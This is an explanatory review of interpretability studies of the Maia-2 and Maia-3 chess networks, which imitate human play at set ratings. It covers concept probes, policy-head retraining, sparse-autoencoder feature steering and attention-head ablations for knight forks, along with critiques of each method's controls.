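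The extra term, s · k, doesn't depend on the query token, so a rating makes all the tokens in a head attend more, or less, to a particular feature of the board. In the first block, the keys and values depend only on the board, so the rating changes the weights each head uses to mix eight fixed vectors, but not the vectors themselves.

Tang and colleagues found that changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

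### Positions where a higher rating prevents a blunder

Jiao and colleagues consider two explanations for Maia-2's mistakes at low ratings. A low rating might make the network represent relevant chess concepts, such as a threat to a knight, less consistently, or the network might represent them as well as it does at high ratings but give them less influence over the move.

To compare these explanations, they looked for positions where Maia-2 chooses a worse move up to some rating and Stockfish's best move at every rating above it. They found 2.28 million such positions on Lichess and kept the 1.15 million in which the move chosen at the lowest rating reduces the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They gave both players the same rating throughout.

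These positions give a clear contrast but are not typical. In Tang and colleagues' tests, only about 22% of positions had a clean switch from a worse move to the best one.

The switch also concerns only the top-ranked move, so a gradual change can look abrupt. In one puzzle from Tang and colleagues, the player can give checkmate in one move. Maia-2's probability for that move rises from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, a change of only about 1.1 in log odds, and the move becomes the top choice at 1500. In a case like this, the network clearly has some of the information it needs even at low ratings, where it ranks another move first.

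### Reading 172 concepts at every rating

Jiao and colleagues listed 172 concepts that a program can label from the board alone. Of these, 128 concern threats on individual squares. For example, one concept is true if the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks, pins, open files and danger to the king. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rated move deals with at least one of these concepts that the low-rated move does not.

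Each combination of concept, skill condition and transformer block had its own linear probe, trained on the average of the eight tokens. Half the examples contained the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy barely changed with the rating; for a typical concept, its standard deviation across the 11 conditions was 0.57 percentage points.

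Probes could still do equally well at every rating if the model stored the concepts differently at each one. To check this, Jiao and colleagues applied each probe to activations from the other ratings without retraining it. Mean accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. The drop was larger between the extremes, where probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest, with errors rising from roughly 4% to 7%. The rating therefore alters the representation somewhat, but the same probes can still read most of the information.

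### Why the probes might be stable anyway

Part of this stability may come from Maia-2's design. The convolutional network processes the board before the rating enters, and each transformer block adds its output to the existing tokens, so board features stay in the residual stream at every rating. A probe could detect a threat from those features even if the transformer blocks made no use of it. Tang and colleagues had already pointed out that probes placed before the rating enters must give the same results at every rating. Training Jiao and colleagues' probes there too would show how much the transformer blocks contribute. If these earlier probes also reached 96%, the later ones might only be detecting what the convolutional network had already encoded.

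The examples without the concept may also be too easy to distinguish from those with it. Every example of a threat to the player's piece on e4 has one of the player's pieces there, but an example without the threat may not. If a fifth of the examples without the threat did, a probe that detected only the piece would be right on all the threats and four fifths of the other examples, for an accuracy of 90%. It would do equally well at every rating, because changing the rating doesn't change the position. Jiao and colleagues balanced the numbers of examples with and without each concept, but don't describe matching them for the presence of a piece. A harder test would use only positions with a piece on the square and measure whether the probe can detect if that piece has enough defenders.

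The choice of concepts also matters. Tang and colleagues found that probes detected whether the player had two bishops, or could capture the opponent's queen, about equally well at every rating. But Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became easier to read as the rating rose. Jiao and colleagues' list includes the first two concepts but not the engine's evaluation, because they wanted labels that need no search. They acknowledge that it also leaves out planning over several moves. Jiao and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against weaker encoding of simple facts about the board at lower ratings, but Tang and colleagues' results give some evidence that the overall evaluation is encoded more weakly.

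That evidence has another possible explanation. Maia-2 also learns to predict who will win, and beginners often fail to win good positions. At low ratings, an engine's evaluation predicts the result less well, so training rewards the network less for preserving it. Tang and colleagues found that the evaluation was harder to read after the attention blocks than before them, and suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. The two studies' numbers also can't be compared directly, because the newer probing code extends the earlier analysis and does not reproduce it exactly, according to CSSLab's *Maia-2*, the model's official code repository.

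### Retraining only the last layer

If a low-rated state contains what the network needs to find the best move, a different policy head might be able to extract it. Jiao and colleagues froze everything before the policy head, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, and retrained a separate copy of the head for each of 71 concepts. They used positions where the best move dealt with the concept and the lowest-rated move did not, and trained each head to choose the best move at every rating.

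They also tried amplifying internal features related to each concept, with randomly chosen features as a control. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions it had not trained on:

| Rating condition | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
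| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original network always fails at the lowest rating because Jiao and colleagues selected only positions where it does. Its 14.4% in the first row must therefore come from the other condition in that group, 1100 to 1199.

Retraining the head removed most of the difference between ratings. At the ratings where the original network chose a worse move, the retrained heads ignored the relevant concept in 4.1% of cases, down from 93.7%, and blundered in 8.0%, down from 52.5%.

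These heads had trained on low-rated states, so they might have learned special rules for those states. Jiao and colleagues therefore trained another set using only states from the highest rating. At ratings below 1200, the new heads still chose the best move 80.0% of the time.

### Hidden knowledge or a new habit?

Jiao and colleagues argue that the better decisions were available in the low-rated states, because a linear head can only reweight what the frozen network already represents. This seems right about the information in those states, but the head also learned in training which moves tend to be correct in these positions.

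For some concepts, very few moves can be correct. One such concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e4. In every training and test position for this concept, the best move captures that piece. A head could do well by raising the logits of all moves to e4. It would still need to favor the right capturing piece, but often only one or two pieces can capture on e4.

Jiao and colleagues checked whether the retrained heads had just become better at chess overall by applying each one to positions selected for other concepts. In the 1200–1399 rating group and above, the retrained heads did worse on average than the original head. This rules out a general improvement, but a head that had only learned a habit of capturing on e4 would also do worse on those positions.

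Training on the highest rating alone does not rule out such a habit either. In the selected positions, the original head already chooses the best move at the highest rating, so further training can only increase that move's lead. Suppose the best move leads by 0.5 logits at the highest rating and trails by 1.5 at the lowest. If training adds 3 to that move's logit at both ratings, the head will choose it at both. The transfer of the probes suggests that the states at different ratings are similar enough for this to happen.

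A better test would use positions where the piece on e4 is poorly defended but capturing it is a mistake. A head that had learned only to capture would take the piece, while one that drew on more of Maia-2's chess knowledge should often avoid the mistake. Another useful test would be to train the same kind of head on the eight tokens as they are before the rating enters. If this head recovered the best move nearly as often, the result would be due mostly to the shared convolutional network, not to what the transformer blocks computed when given a low rating.

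### Amplifying features of the position

The other intervention leaves the head unchanged and uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, most of which are zero for any given input. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

where λ sets how strongly to favour using few features. The aim is for each feature to correspond to something recognisable, though the training doesn't guarantee it.

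Jiao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on the MLP output of each transformer block, using 16,384 features to represent a 1,024-dimensional vector. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well they distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied 1 to 20 of the top-ranked features in the second block by a factor of 2 to 20, converted the result back into an activation vector, and ran the rest of the network.

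Multiplication can't activate a feature that is at zero, so when amplifying concept features corrects a move, those features must already have been active in the low-rated state. Amplification is a useful addition to the head experiment because it doesn't change the rules that turn activations into moves. The smaller improvement, to 42.7%, may therefore be better evidence of unused information than the 82.8% from retraining.

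The random control is weaker than it looks because most of the 16,384 features are inactive in any one position, so multiplying a random selection will often change very little. A fairer control would use random features that are active about as often as the concept features.

Jiao and colleagues also report that steering left the encoding of concepts practically unchanged. Probe accuracy rose by an average of 0.86 points, which is within their 1-point equivalence margin but larger than the typical standard deviation of 0.57 points between ratings. Such a small rise probably doesn't account for a 28-point improvement in choosing the best move. Still, retraining the head separates the use of knowledge from its encoding more cleanly than steering does, because retraining can't alter the activations.

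### Where the rating takes effect

Both interventions act after the last point where the rating enters Maia-2. Jiao and colleagues say that recovering a move does not show where the network normally adjusts its play, or that it does so only by changing how it uses concepts.

Maia-2's design allows a more direct look, because the ratings affect only the queries, and the queries affect only the attention weights. Every difference between a high-rated run and a low-rated run must therefore start in those weights. Imposing all the attention weights from a run at the highest rating on a run at the lowest would make the second run produce the same moves as the first.

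Imposing the weights of one head at a time would be more informative. Maia-2 has 32 attention heads, 16 in each block, so there would be few tests to run. If imposing one head's high-rating weights turned many blunders into best moves, researchers could see which of the eight board features receives less weight from that head at low ratings, then check whether that feature carries information about the missed threat. If it does, a low rating would weaken the threat's influence by reducing the attention given to that feature.

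Jiao and colleagues take their results as a reason to test a model under several conditions before judging what it can do. They don't claim that language models asked to act like novices work the same way, or that weak answers are deliberate concealment.

### Networks trained separately for each rating

Before Maia-2, researchers trained a separate network to imitate each skill level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the original Maia, a family of nine networks that predict human moves, each trained on games by players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Each network has its own weights, so one trained on weaker players might never learn to represent the threats they miss.

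*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* used concept probes to study networks trained to imitate human play at different skill levels. For many concepts, the probes worked better on networks that imitated stronger players. They worked best in early layers for simple concepts and in later layers for complex ones.

This is consistent with the stable probe results in Maia-2. Maia-2 uses the same convolutional network for every rating, so a feature that helps predict experts' moves is also present when the rating is low. A network trained only on beginners' games is less likely to learn that feature. The same bad move could therefore come from missing knowledge in a beginner's network and from unused knowledge in Maia-2.

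Separately trained networks can also differ for reasons unrelated to skill, such as their random starting weights. In Tang and colleagues' checkmate puzzle, the original Maia network for players rated 1100 found the winning move, but the network for players rated 1700 missed it. Across a large sample, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only about 1% of positions for the original Maia, compared with 27% for Maia-2. Training several networks at each rating would show whether their concepts differ more between ratings than between training runs at the same rating.

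### Maia-3 receives the rating at the start

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a successor, Maia-3, which has one token for each of the 64 squares. A token contains the square's contents in the current position and the seven before it, along with a vector for each player's rating. Maia-3 builds the vector for a rating k from two learned vectors, one weak and one strong:

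rating vector = (1 − k/5000) × weak + (k/5000) × strong

A rating of 1000 mixes 80% of the weak vector with 20% of the strong one, while a rating of 2000 mixes 60% with 40%. Changing the rating therefore moves the input along a straight line, much as changing the commanded return does in a decision transformer. The largest version of Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves in a standard test, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2.

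Maia-3 would be a better model on which to repeat the concept probes, because the rating is present from the first layer and every feature the network computes from the pieces can depend on it. If the probes were still equally accurate at all ratings, the result could not be explained, as it can in Maia-2, by the board features being computed before the rating is introduced. The probes would still need examples that can't be classified just by checking whether a square is occupied, because the positions of the pieces are also part of Maia-3's input.

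The earlier positions complicate the experiment because they show the last few moves, which might reveal something about the players' strength. Maia-3 could therefore combine the supplied rating with one it infers. Monroe and colleagues found that adding seven past positions substantially improved its predictions, but extending this to 31 did not improve them significantly further. They don't test whether the improvement comes from inferring skill or from following the players' plans.

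Monroe and colleagues also studied the network's attention scores, which add a part based on the contents of squares to a part based on their geometry, such as which squares are a knight's move apart. The geometric part for a given square was fairly consistent from one position to another, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for the content part. They then trained a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what MLP layers compute. Many of its 8,192 features responded to forks, pins and other patterns on particular squares. Monroe and colleagues call this work preliminary, and they don't compare the features at different ratings.

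### The head that looked like a fork detector

David Litman studied one tactic in more detail, beginning with *When Does a Chess Transformer See a Knight Fork* (2026). In this tactic, a knight attacks the enemy king and queen at once. The king must escape, so the knight can usually capture the queen on the next move. Litman used the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers, and set it to a rating of 2700.

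In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman used the logit lens, which applies the final output layer to the residual stream at earlier points, to find where the network selects the fork. Litman reports that about 92% of forks first passed a chosen logit threshold after the attention step in layer 5 (counting from zero), compared with only about 18% of second-best moves. Ablating head 5 in that layer lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, and the fork stopped being the top move in 62 of 100 positions. No other head in the layer had a similar effect.

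Such a head could easily pass for a fork detector, but all of those forks were knight moves. When Litman tried pawns that fork a king and queen, ablating the head changed the move's logit by only 0.10. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* therefore drops the original interpretation and describes a head that grades knight moves. Ablation had these average effects on moves other than forks:

| Type of knight move | Change in logit after ablation |
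|---|---|
| Good, makes a threat | −0.67 |
| Good, makes no threat | −0.30 |
| Bad, makes a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, makes no threat | +0.78 |

The intact head supports the good moves and suppresses the bad ones, especially those that achieve nothing.

Some of this pattern may come from how Litman sorted the moves. Litman counted the network's own top choice as a good move and a low-probability move as a bad one. The head helps determine those probabilities, so moves it supports are more likely to be counted as good. Sorting the moves with Stockfish would avoid this. The contrast between knights and pawns doesn't have this problem.

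A similar mistake is possible with Jiao and colleagues' concept features. They selected the features that best separated positions with a concept from positions without it, but a feature can do this by responding to something that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a feature selected for knight forks might respond to any strong knight move.

### How the rating changes the route to a fork

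The posts examined only high-skill settings. In the first post, Litman predicted that tactics would become readable in earlier layers as the rating rose. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and found the opposite.

This study used a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 with 16 attention heads in each of eight layers. Litman ablated each head in turn and measured the absolute change in the fork's logit. The average depth of the heads, weighted by these changes, is

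average depth = sum of (layer × change in logit) / sum of changes in logit

If ablating heads in layers 2 and 6 has equal effects and ablating any other head has none, the average depth is 4. If the effect in layer 6 triples, the average becomes 5, even though the effect in layer 2 hasn't changed.

The average depth increased with every 100-point step in rating from 700 to 2500, rising in total by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. More than half of the change for knights came between 700 and 1100. The effect of one head in layer 2 stayed roughly constant, while the effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew to between four and eight times their original size. At 2500, those two heads accounted for 30% of the total for knight forks.

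A second measurement, without ablation, gave a similar result. As the rating rose, the fork's logit took more layers to reach three quarters of its final value.

The shift is only partly specific to tactics, because quiet moves and blunders also came to depend on deeper heads. In one comparison, the average depth increased by 0.85 layers for knight forks and by 0.34 for the best other move in the same positions. The shift was no larger for longer puzzles than for short ones, so the extra depth doesn't seem to reflect how many moves ahead a player would need to look. Litman also found that the shift wasn't just due to greater confidence, since blunders depended on deeper heads even as their probability fell.

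The ablation measure uses one move's logit rather than the difference between two moves' logits, so it also counts heads that raise every move's logit equally. If more such heads become active at high ratings, they could explain some of the general shift.

The main results come from positions where the fork is the network's top move at every rating. They show that Maia-3 can arrive at the same move in different ways, but not what happens when a low rating makes it miss the fork, the kind of case Jiao and colleagues selected. The layer 5 head whose effect grows with rating seems to attend from valuable pieces to squares where a knight could fork them. Its smaller effect at low ratings could mean that it identifies those squares less clearly, or that it identifies them equally well but has less influence on the move. Training probes to find those squares after layer 5, in positions where only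 the high-rated network plays the fork, would help distinguish between these explanations.
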